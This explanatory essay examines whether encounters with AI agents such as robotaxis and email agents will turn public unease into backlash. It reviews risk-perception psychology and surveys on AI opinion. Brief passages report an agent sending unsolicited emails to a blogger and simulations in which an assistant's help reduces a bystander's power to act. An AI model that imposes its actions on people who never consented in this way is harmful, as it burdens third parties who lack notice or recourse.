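# Predicting Public Backlash Against AI Agents

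## What counts as an encounter with an AI agent, and what counts as a backlash

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, operating software or driving a car. Companies released or substantially upgraded most of the leading agents in 2024 and 2025, when Americans already had a poor opinion of AI. Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 63 per cent of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent thought it was advancing too slowly.

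An AI agent once sent the writer of the blog AI Weirdness six unsolicited emails within a minute. It seems to have chosen the writer because their name comes up in searches for "AI writers".

Six emails are too small a nuisance to make anyone protest at a council meeting. But as the number of agents grows, more people will encounter one without seeking it out. Will direct contact with agents turn public unease into active opposition?

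### Agents and chatbots

When someone asks a chatbot which sofa to buy, it produces text, and the person then buys a sofa or doesn't. An agent's output, as AI Weirdness describes it, goes straight into another program as a command to do something, such as run a search, delete a file, or charge the sofa to the user's credit card.

That description fits software built on language models but not a driverless car, so a more general one helps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is how complex its goals are, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. ChatGPT-3.5, a chat-only product, scores 2 on both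 autonomy and efficacy because it can affect the world only through a person who reads its text and acts on it. A car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, scores 4 on both. The chatbot scores higher on generality, 3 to 2, because the car can only drive. The main difference between the two is that the car affects the world without needing a person to act on its output.

An encounter can shift from advice to action within a single product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, of which 12 are chat applications with tools attached, such as ChatGPT Agent. A user can ask one of these for advice and then, in the same window, tell it to act on that advice. Five more work mainly through a web browser or directly on a phone or computer. The other 13 are business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which firms use to automate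 their own tasks. These platforms reach customers and staff who had no part in choosing them.

The Index included only systems that had write access to a computer, could take at least three actions in a row without step-by-step instructions, and were general-purpose. The last requirement excludes driverless cars. It makes sense for a catalogue of software but would be a poor fit for a study of public reaction, because driverless cars are the agents people can see on the street.

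The wider definition still excludes some famous grievances. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own behaviour. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) classifies this defence as blaming the AI system. Under the wider definition, the customer did not encounter an agent, because the chatbot took no action.

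Driverless taxis are the most visible AI agents of late 2026. Waymo had reached 14 US cities by September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and was giving about 51,000 rides a day in California that month (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Yet agents are rarely what people mean by "AI". When Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots, while AI agents and driverless cars each drew less than 0.5 per cent.

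Some of that silence may come from people not knowing they have met an agent. Most of the products in the Index do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. An encounter with an agent is any occasion when a person directs one, comes near one or is on the receiving end of its actions, whether or not the person realises it. But only an encounter that people recognise can change what they think of agents, so someone who thinks a salesman wrote an agent's pushy email will resent the salesman instead of the agent.

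### User, bystander, recipient

A user chooses to use the agent, like someone who tells a browser agent to reorder groceries. A bystander is near an agent that someone else is using, like a colleague in a video meeting where another participant has brought an automated note-taker. A recipient, like the blogger with six emails, hears from an agent or is affected by its actions without having asked.

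When a robotaxi drives down a street, the passenger who hailed it is a user, the cyclist in the next lane is a bystander, and a driver whose bumper it touches is a recipient. These roles describe a person's part in one encounter, so the passenger becomes a bystander after getting out.

The three groups differ greatly in size. Hubbard's figures for California in the third quarter of 2026 show 4.08 million rides and 33.3 million miles, with no rider aboard for 47.9 per cent of those miles. Nearly everyone the cars passed on those roughly 16 million empty miles was a bystander. Waymo reported 201 collisions for the quarter, including even minor contact, so recipients in that sense are very rare. Users are common, and bystanders, whom nobody counts, must outnumber them many times over.

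Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to download the app and hail a car since the middle of October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Cyclists in those cities had no similar choice about sharing the road with the cars. Computer scientists have tended to overlook this difference between users and bystanders. Agency law, the body of rules about people who act on behalf of others, has three parties: the principal who gives the authority, the agent who acts on it, and the third party who deals with the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that the computer-science concept has only two, the agent and whoever sets its objective. The law protects third parties because they would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the gains from an agent's dealings and disown the harm.

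An agent can also leave a bystander worse off without malfunctioning or intending harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grid worlds in which an assistant helps one person while a second person shares the space. In 27 to 96 per cent of those worlds, depending largely on the assistant's objective and abilities, the help reduced the second person's power to act. In the paper, "bystander" means anyone "who never consented to being affected", which covers recipients too. These simulations cannot show how real people would feel about losing that power.

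Remedies also tend to go to the user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identified clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items in its corpus, but rarely found that those people were notified of the action or given a way to challenge it.

This matters for backlash because the three groups can respond in different ways. An annoyed user can stop using the agent, but a bystander or recipient can only put up with it, complain, vote, sue or do damage. That list includes most of the actions that make up a backlash. So there is reason to expect opposition to start with people who did not choose the agent, but this reasoning needs evidence before anyone relies on it.

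### Backlash and its lookalikes

A backlash is a fast rise in opposition that shows in action, such as boycotts, vandalism, votes, lawsuits and bans. Political scientists often use narrower definitions. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer from a political science site for the public, requires a reaction that is intense, enduring and widespread, and that could damage the cause that provoked it. Karen Alter and Michael Zürn say a backlash must aim to restore an earlier state of affairs, have extraordinary goals and tactics, and enter mainstream debate. In a University of Mainz paper, Speyer objects that backlash defined this way is hard to distinguish from other known kinds of resistance.

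The plainer definition has an advantage for forecasting because an observer can apply it while events are still happening. Whether a reaction lasts is clear only later, and judging whether it damaged its cause requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The plainer definition does include some outbursts that will look trivial in five years. Breadth must remain part of it, however, because a rise in opposition means more people are acting.

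Four things are easy to mistake for a backlash, and the most common is dislike in polls. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of adults expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and only 16 per cent expected a positive effect. But respondents took a few seconds to answer and gave up nothing by doing so.

Refusing to use an AI agent does not by itself count as backlash. A YouGov survey found that 56 per cent of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24 per cent would insist on approving every transaction. Among the half of adults who do not use chatbots, 60 per cent told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason. These people are declining a product without trying to stop others from buying it. Refusal becomes a boycott, and so a possible backlash, when people organise and ask others to refuse as well.

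Expert criticism can attract a lot of attention without being widely shared. In 2023, thousands of people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which started a worldwide debate about AI risk. Much of the public may agree with such a letter or may never have heard of it, and the signatures don't show which.

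The ordinary politics of a new industry is the hardest thing to separate from a backlash against AI. Any business that needs land, power and permits will face hearings, conditions and delays. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists places that have temporarily halted construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. Those pauses stem from worries about permits and the electricity grid as well as public anger, and a town might pause a quarry for similar reasons. Peculiar, Missouri, went further, in what was a backlash by any reasonable test. Under intense public pressure over a proposed $1.5 billion data centre, its Board of Aldermen voted in October 2024 to remove data centres from the town's permitted land uses.

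The objections in Peculiar were to a very large building, and people could raise them without ever encountering an agent, so they were not a backlash against agents. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this kind of confusion runs through the whole subject. Vandals left graffiti on Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, calling for data centres to be burned, while posters at protests show anything from killer robots to figures on water use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" does not name a single thing, that the alarm about it is a moral panic (public outrage out of proportion to the actual harm), and that treating AI as one autonomous force flatters the companies that sell it. They also object to the word "agent", which in their view obscures the role of the people who build and deploy these systems.

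Their point about targets is right, so we have to ask what each protest, ban or act of vandalism was against. The diagnosis of panic is less convincing as a general account, since the aldermen of Peculiar, for example, knew exactly what they were banning.

### Booing and small petitions

In May 2026 a Florida property executive, Gloria Caulfield, told graduates at a commencement ceremony that AI was the next Industrial Revolution, and the crowd booed. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* treated the booing as a sign of the wider public mood. Booing is a kind of public, collective action, and it takes slightly more nerve than answering a survey. But it constrains no one, the people who boo lose nothing by it, and this crowd was booing praise of AI in general.

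The motive can also be unclear. Graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he praised AI in a speech that same month. University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026) notes that students were already protesting over Schmidt's record. Booing therefore belongs with the polls, as a more vivid expression of dislike. It would matter more if the same students later organised a boycott or turned out to vote on a ballot measure.

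A petition that few people sign fails to count as a backlash for a different reason. Signing is an action with a definite demand, and the demand may be only about agents, such as a ban on automated sales calls, but too few people have taken part. The activist Guido Reichstadter made about as great a personal sacrifice as protesters make when he refused food in protest at Anthropic and the race towards human-level AI, but one man's action is little evidence of how the public is moving. If a petition grew from two hundred names to two hundred thousand in a month, and a legislature took it up, it would count as a backlash.

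### Why prediction is hard

People's stated attitudes are a weak guide to what they will do. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 69 per cent of US adults expect AI to weaken the bonds between people, and that 65 per cent had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. At least 34 per cent of adults must therefore belong to both groups. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August.

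People can think a technology is bad for society and still find it useful without being hypocrites. Poll questions are also about AI in general, while any action people take has to target something specific. And most people don't picture an agent when they think of AI, so a poll about "AI" is at best an indirect measure of how they would react to one.

Dislike sometimes turns into action. Axios reports that developers cancelled a record number of US data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid resistance from local communities, even though the public was using chatbots more. One likely reason for the difference is that a data centre has an address, neighbours and a permit that a council can refuse, whereas a chatbot has none of these. Some agents are more like data centres and others more like chatbots. A robotaxi needs a regulator's permission and drives past people's homes, while an agent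 that sends email needs no permit and its recipient may not know whom to complain to. A forecaster can't predict which of the two will run into trouble from a single national figure for how people feel about AI.

The backlashes that people remember are a biased sample, because those that happened left riots, statutes and court cases, while those that were feared but never came left almost no record. According to a Good Authority explainer, genuine backlash is rare. It gives the example of gay rights, where many liberals worried that rapid legal change would set the cause back, but those worries proved premature in most cases. Warnings of backlash can also be tactical. In the 1950s, opponents of school desegregation in the United States predicted white resentment, often disingenuously, to slow integration. Forecasters who reason only from the famous cases will therefore expect backlash too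 often, but they will expect it too seldom if they count every warning as a failed prediction, because some warnings were never sincere forecasts.

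## How psychologists measure what makes a technology frightening

People fear some technologies far more than their death tolls would suggest, yet tolerate others that kill thousands of people a year with little protest. Since the late 1960s, researchers have tried to explain this difference and use the explanation to predict how the public will react to new technologies. Most of this work uses the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for a few dimensions that explain the ratings.

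### Starr and voluntary risk

The paradigm began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who asked in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969) how many accidental deaths society will accept in exchange for a technology's benefits. Starr compared historical figures for deaths and benefits rather than using a questionnaire, assuming that society finds an acceptable balance between the two by trial, error and correction. Researchers call this the revealed preference method because it infers what people want from what they have done.

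*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises the two rules that Starr drew from the figures. The risk that people accept from an activity grows roughly with the cube of its benefit, so they accept about eight times as much risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial. For the same benefit, people will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from something they choose to do, such as skiing, as from something they cannot easily avoid, such as preservatives in food. If that second rule held for AI agents, the cyclists around a robotaxi would demand far more safety than its passengers would.

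People can live with a risk for years without agreeing to it, so a death rate doesn't show whether they accept it. A man may take a dangerous job because there is no other work in town, and a shopper can't refuse an additive that nobody has told her about. The jobs people take and the things they buy show consent only when they know the risk and have an alternative they can afford.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly whether the risks of 30 activities and technologies were acceptable, in a survey called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* Respondents found the current risk acceptable in only 40 per cent of their judgements and wanted the hazard made safer in half. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) report these figures in *What makes risk acceptable?* They repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans, who found the risk acceptable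 in 66 per cent of judgements and wanted the hazard made safer in 26 per cent. Even in 2013, people objected to many of the risks that Starr's method would count as accepted.

The survey also weakened the case for voluntariness, which had almost no correlation with perceived risk in the 1978 ratings (0.08, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). In 2013, the hazards people rated as involuntary tended to be the ones they rated as uncontrollable (a correlation of 0.80) and new (0.71). Control and familiarity may therefore explain as much of Starr's thousandfold gap as choice does.

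Fox-Glassman and Weber did find an effect of voluntariness once they held the other ratings constant. Each point towards "involuntary" on a seven-point scale added about 10 points to perceived risk, on a measure where average scores ranged from 17 to 77. But they had only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, and the same analysis also linked greater controllability to higher perceived risk. There is little reason to trust one result and not the other.

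### Nine questions about thirty hazards

The 1978 survey covered 30 hazards, including bicycles, swimming, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. One group ranked them by risk of death, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. A separate group did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then said whether each hazard was acceptable as it stood and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

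The last part supplied the data for the map. Participants rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
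- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Researchers then average each rating across participants. In 2013, the average dread rating was 5.28 for nuclear power and 1.61 for bicycles. The averages form a grid of 30 rows and nine columns, which doesn't include individual participants' ratings.

Factor analysis reduces the nine columns to two. The grid below is small enough to check by eye and uses invented ratings, in which 7 is always the most worrying score.

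| Hazard (invented ratings) | Dread | Likely to be fatal | Unknown to those exposed | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dam | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| New sweetener | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Gene-edited virus | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The "dread" and "fatal" columns rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.92, and so do "unknown" and "new". The correlation between a column from one pair and a column from the other is only 0.19 or −0.19, so the four columns measure little more than two things. Factor analysis finds the few underlying dimensions that best reproduce a pattern like this. In this grid, one dimension represents dread and fatality, the other represents strangeness, and together they account for 98 per cent of the variation.

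A scale's "loading" on a dimension is its correlation with that dimension. Dread and fatality both load at 0.98 on one dimension, and "unknown" and "new" both load at 0.98 on the other. A hazard's position on each dimension is roughly its average rating on the two scales that load highly on that dimension. The bicycle is at (1.5, 1.5), the dam at (6.5, 1.5), the sweetener at (1.5, 6.5), and the virus at (6.5, 6.5), so they form the corners of a square on a chart.

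Researchers name each dimension themselves, based on which scales correlate most strongly with it, and their labels can be disputed. In the 1978 data, one dimension accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and reflected nearly all the scales, including voluntariness, control, newness and much of dread. The other accounted for 21 per cent and mostly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal.

The two axes people now cite, dread and unknown risk, come from later work, mainly Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). Dread covers lack of control, catastrophic and fatal effects, gut-level fear, and an unfair split between those who bear the risk and those who benefit. Unknown risk covers effects that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood. Several studies also found a third axis, the number of people exposed.

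### From the map to demands for regulation

Slovic and colleagues claimed that a hazard's position on the map predicts quite well how risky laypeople think the hazard is and how they want government to treat it. Dread mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it.

*Rating the Risks*, an early study in the same programme, compared how students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and risk experts rated the same 30 hazards. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that they seemed to treat "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. Laypeople's ratings followed deaths only moderately. Yet the students' and League members' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, how lethal a mishap would be, and their own estimates of deaths in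 a normal year and a disastrous one. None of the nine scales was related to the experts' ratings. On this account, a regulator who points out that a technology kills few people is not addressing the public's main concerns.

The correlations behind the claim are fairly high. In 1978, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with dread and 0.67 with the likelihood of death. Its correlation with the wish for a safer version was 0.75 or 0.66, depending on the group of participants. In later ratings by 95 laypeople, the correlation between perceived risk and the wish for a safer version was 0.81.

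But people who say on a questionnaire that they want a risk reduced are only expressing an attitude. Cole and Withey (1981) objected that researchers assumed perceived risk weighs heavily in decisions to oppose a technology, though nobody had measured how much it does. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that social processes determine which risks a society fears, and that studies of individual thinking leave those processes out. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued that disputes about risk are really about who has the right to decide and who bears the hazards. Slovic and colleagues fairly replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle every question, though this concedes a good deal to the critics.

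The 2013 repeat seemed to cast more doubt on the link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety. The correlation fell to 0.25 in one group and 0.19 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 hazards, yet participants on average wanted almost no change in that risk.

Some of the other answers are strange enough to cast doubt on this result too. The participants who had rated risks wanted skiing and police work each to be about 12 times safer, but were content with the existing risk of smoking. A fault in the question or the data seems more likely than a real change in what Americans want. The older correlations remain the better evidence, but they come from small and unusual groups, the best known of which consisted of League of Women Voters members in Oregon and their husbands.

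### Risk, benefit and liking

People who think a technology is risky also tend to think it is not very useful, an inverse relation that Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic documented in 1994. This is odd because few people would keep using something both dangerous and useless, so actual risk and benefit ought, if anything, to go together.

In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed that people use an "affect heuristic", judging both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it. If they like it, they judge the benefit high and the risk low.

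Finucane's group tested this in two ways. They put participants under time pressure, which gave them less time to deliberate, and the inverse relation grew stronger. They also gave participants information about only a technology's risks or only its benefits. Participants told that the benefits were high, for instance, often judged the risks to be lower.

Neither the 1978 survey nor Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey found an inverse relation, or any other link, between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 hazards. The design of the 2013 survey explains part of this. Different people rated risks and benefits, and the researchers told each group to ignore the other quality, so one person's liking for motorcycles could not influence both ratings. But feelings that most people share should still have shown up in both sets of averages, so affect can't fully explain how people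 rate such a varied list.

It also matters whose benefits people are asked about. The surveys asked about benefits to society. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalysed some of the classic ratings and found that perceived benefits to the individual did significantly affect how risky a hazard seemed.

The user of an AI agent gets a benefit that a bystander or recipient usually doesn't. If perceived benefit lowers perceived risk, a robotaxi passenger will think the car safer than a nearby cyclist does, even when both have read the same accident statistics.

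### What averages hide

Claire Marris and colleagues objected in 1997 that averaging makes people look more alike than they are. An average dread score of 3 could describe a town where everyone is slightly uneasy, or one where a third of the residents are terrified (a score of 7) and the rest don't care (a score of 1). Crowded council meetings are much more likely in the second town.

Slovic and colleagues had already used their own data from the 95 laypeople to test, one hazard at a time, whether people who found a hazard riskier also rated it differently on the other scales. The correlation between perceived risk and the wish for more safety was 0.81 across hazards but averaged 0.43 across people. Dread had a correlation of at least 0.20 with perceived risk for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Voluntariness had almost no correlation with perceived risk except for pesticides, which people rated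 as somewhat riskier if they thought exposure was involuntary.

They called this "modest support" and gave reasons to expect low numbers. People make careless mistakes, and some avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely. Averaging over a group cancels much of that noise. Also, if everyone gives nuclear power a 7 for dread, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do. In 1982, a team led by Gerald Gardner avoided this last problem by recruiting people who were bound to disagree about nuclear power, including Sierra Club members, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Across the 367 individuals, they found many of the relationships that had appeared in the averages.

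The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made this criticism most forcefully. He argued that the paradigm's scales explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals in perceived risk, and that its impressive figures come from averaging people's ratings. He thought it also left out important beliefs, such as the feeling that a technology tampers with nature. In 2005, Michael Siegrist, Carmen Keller and Henk Kiers took a more constructive approach, using a form of factor analysis that keeps individuals in the data as a third dimension alongside hazards and scales.

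The critics and defenders are partly answering different questions. Averages are good at showing which of 30 hazards a population will worry about most, but they predict poorly which people will worry. A backlash depends on a minority who care enough to act.

### Whether there are two dimensions

The order in which people ranked the 30 hazards by risk changed little between 1978 and 2013 (a correlation of 0.83), and two dimensions still accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the nine scales. However, the dread dimension grew from 21 to 37 per cent of the variation and came to include involuntariness and lack of control.

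Ratings of individual hazards also changed. Nuclear power was an extreme case on both axes in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth for unknown risk. Vaccinations rose on both axes, although they had become safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for exact comparison, but the vaccine result suggests that people don't always become less afraid of a technology over time.

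In 2013, people gave higher risk ratings to the hazards they considered better understood. This result on the unknown axis is the opposite of what one would expect if strangeness frightens people. The likely reason is that the list of hazards dates from the 1970s, and its best-understood hazards now include smoking and handguns, which kill a lot of people. Because nothing on the list is new, it can't show much about how people react to novelty.

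Research on other hazards has found a less simple structure. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports surveys of Americans about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together in all four cases, as did the two "unknown" scales. But in two cases, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. These two qualities most clearly distinguish the recipient of an agent's actions from its user. If they can vary independently of dread, people could feel that a technology was imposed on them even if it scored low on dread.

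The largest test so far is the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 sources of risk from *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024). One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky each source seemed, and another of 2,360 rated the sources on the nine classic scales. Two dimensions explained almost 80 per cent of the variation, but the larger explained most of that, and the smaller explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. Some of the scales meant to measure the "unknown" dimension correlated at least as strongly with dread.

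The old questionnaire did predict perceived risk well, though. Its nine scales together explained 82 per cent of the differences in average ratings, and adding data on which words people associate with each hazard raised that to 91 per cent. The word associations helped mainly by capturing emotional tone and how common a word is, so the nine scales seem to miss some of what people feel.

### Where AI falls

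Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 entries in the Basel norms. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's public launch, so the AI ratings reflect what people thought before most of them had talked to a chatbot.

The most detailed later evidence comes from Germany. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people chosen to match the German population. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI independently drives automobiles". They rated how likely it was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared these ratings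 with those of 119 AI experts, most based in Germany.

| Average over 71 scenarios | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risky | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Useful | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Good overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

People saw the greatest risk in criminals misusing AI (68), AI supervising private life (67) and AI determining warfare (66). They saw the least risk in AI being humorous (−23), making valuable art (−11) and keeping elderly people company in conversation (−6). Older people saw more risk on average, and people who felt they understood AI saw less, but both effects were small.

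These maps plot AI by risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues did not ask about dread, control or voluntariness, so their scores can't be placed on the classic map. The scores do show the inverse relation, since people in the public sample who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among the experts (−0.30).

When Brauner and colleagues predicted each person's overall opinion from their ratings of benefit and risk, perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. For example, the public rated AI-made art one of the least risky items on the list but also one of the most useless (−38), and gave it a negative rating overall (−16). A measure of dread alone would miss people who dislike a use of AI without fearing it.

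The experts saw more risk than the public in AI that knows everything about a person (74 against 61), monitors behaviour in public (62 against 46) or writes the news on its own (70 against 50). The public was far more worried than the experts about AI that flies planes, drives cars or decides on medical treatment.

Only 57 of the 119 people in the expert group described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The rest said they were well informed or knew the basics. Each person saw 15 of the 71 scenarios, so the expert score for each scenario is based on about 25 people and could easily be 20 points out. Each public score is based on more than 200 people.

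Chatbots seem to worry people less than AI in general. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which people thought most chatbot risks unlikely, apart from unhelpful answers and misinformation. The paper's own survey asked 960 Americans about incidents involving a fictional chatbot. Participants readily recognised failures they could see in the output, such as false statements, but many did not know about problems that arise earlier, such as in how developers collect data.

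### Rating four AI systems

The German study partly shows how a chatbot, a robotaxi, an agent that phones strangers and an agent with control of a bank account would score on these measures. The scores below are measured, but only the robotaxi has a closely matching scenario.

| System | Nearest scenario that Brauner and colleagues measured | Public: risk / benefit | Experts: risk / benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
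| Chatbot | AI supports me as a helper in my tasks (fair match) | 2 / 29 | −35 / 76 |
| Robotaxi | AI independently drives automobiles (close match) | 36 / 22 | −11 / 55 |
| Agent that phones strangers | None | – | – |
| Agent with control of a bank account | AI makes independent decisions that affect our lives (loose match) | 53 / −10 | 50 / 19 |

The ratings of AI systems in the next table are guesses, because no measured ratings on the classic scales are available. The first two rows are real averages from the 2013 survey, included for reference. All the scales run from 1 to 7, with 7 the most worrying, so the survey's scale for control is reversed.

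| Hazard, and who is exposed | Source | Involuntary | Uncontrollable | Unknown to the person | Dread | Fatal if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Measured | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Commercial flights | Measured | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Chatbot, user | Guess | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Robotaxi, passenger | Guess | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Robotaxi, cyclist beside it | Guess | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
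| Phone agent, person it calls | Guess | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Bank agent, account holder | Guess | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The robotaxi guesses are based on the figures for cars and planes. A robotaxi crash is about as deadly as any other car crash, but the passenger has given up control, as on a flight, so the guesses for control and dread move towards the aviation figures. The person who gets a call from an agent did not ask for it but can hang up. The bank account holder chose the agent but may not understand what it will do. YouGov found that most Americans would not let an AI shop for them, which suggests a fair amount of unease.

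On the classic map, the robotaxi would rank as the most frightening of the four, and the agent that phones strangers would look fairly harmless. That ranking depends heavily on the last column. Participants in the original survey were told to consider the risk of dying, and the dread axis has emphasized death and catastrophe ever since. An agent that makes unwanted calls or empties a savings account doesn't kill anyone. A version of the survey for AI agents would need questions about losing money, privacy or time, and about whether anyone can undo the damage.

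A survey about AI agents would also need to account for which hazards people see as alike. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people this directly, the answers often differed from what the rating scales implied. For example, people saw homicide as similar to war and terrorism, although they rated it very differently. They may judge an agent that phones them by its likeness to the scam calls they already get, however they would rate it on the nine scales.

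The robotaxi rows are the cleanest test of Starr's idea about choice. The car, the software and the accident record are the same for the passenger and the cyclist, and the guesses differ only on whether each chose to be near the car. If choice matters as much as Starr believed, cyclists will want much stricter rules for robotaxis than passengers do. If control and familiarity explain the effect instead, the two groups will want similar rules.

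## How use of AI has changed opinion of it

Few people have used an AI agent long enough to have a settled view of it, so the best evidence on how use changes opinion comes from chatbots. About half of US adults now use chatbots, and pollsters were asking about AI before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Most chatbot users chose the product, so their opinions are a better guide to those of future agent users than to those of bystanders and recipients.

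Since 2022, Americans have used AI more and liked it less. One hypothesis is that people come to accept AI as they use it, so opposition will fade as more people try it. Another is that using AI makes people dislike it, so any new user could become an opponent. Use and opinion may also change for separate reasons, in which case forecasters learn little about opposition from the number of users.

### Why people might warm to AI

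In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented characters and photographs of faces, some of them once and some 25 times. People tended to prefer the items they had seen most often, although they had gained nothing from them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. If it applies to AI, some of the present fear is unease about something unfamiliar and will wear off. But later experiments found the effect weaker, and sometimes reversed, for things that people disliked at the start, and many people start out disliking AI.

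Many users also find AI helpful, which gives them a more practical reason to warm to it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 30 per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. Only half the sample used chatbots, so about six in ten users reported a gain.

But people often use AI without deciding to. In the same survey, 60 per cent of adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. If much of the growth in use is of this kind, opinion may depend on the news, party politics and worries about work, whatever people think of the tools.

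### Why seeing mistakes puts people off

The best experimental support for the contempt hypothesis comes from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than a person does. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted how each student had ranked against classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also predicted the rankings.

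The experiment randomly split participants into four groups. The first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. The second saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, the third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their entire bonus, and made ten more forecasts. The bonus was one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

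People who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though it was the better bet for everyone. In the admissions task, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasts. Across the five experiments, 741 participants watched both forecasters, and the 610 who saw the model do better were still among the least likely to choose it.

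Two of the experiments used a different task, ranking US states by airline passengers, in which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. The aversion also appeared in these experiments but was weaker. In the smaller one, it was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better.

Seeing the model make fairly small errors lowered participants' confidence in it in all four experiments that varied what they saw, but seeing a person make larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one of the four.

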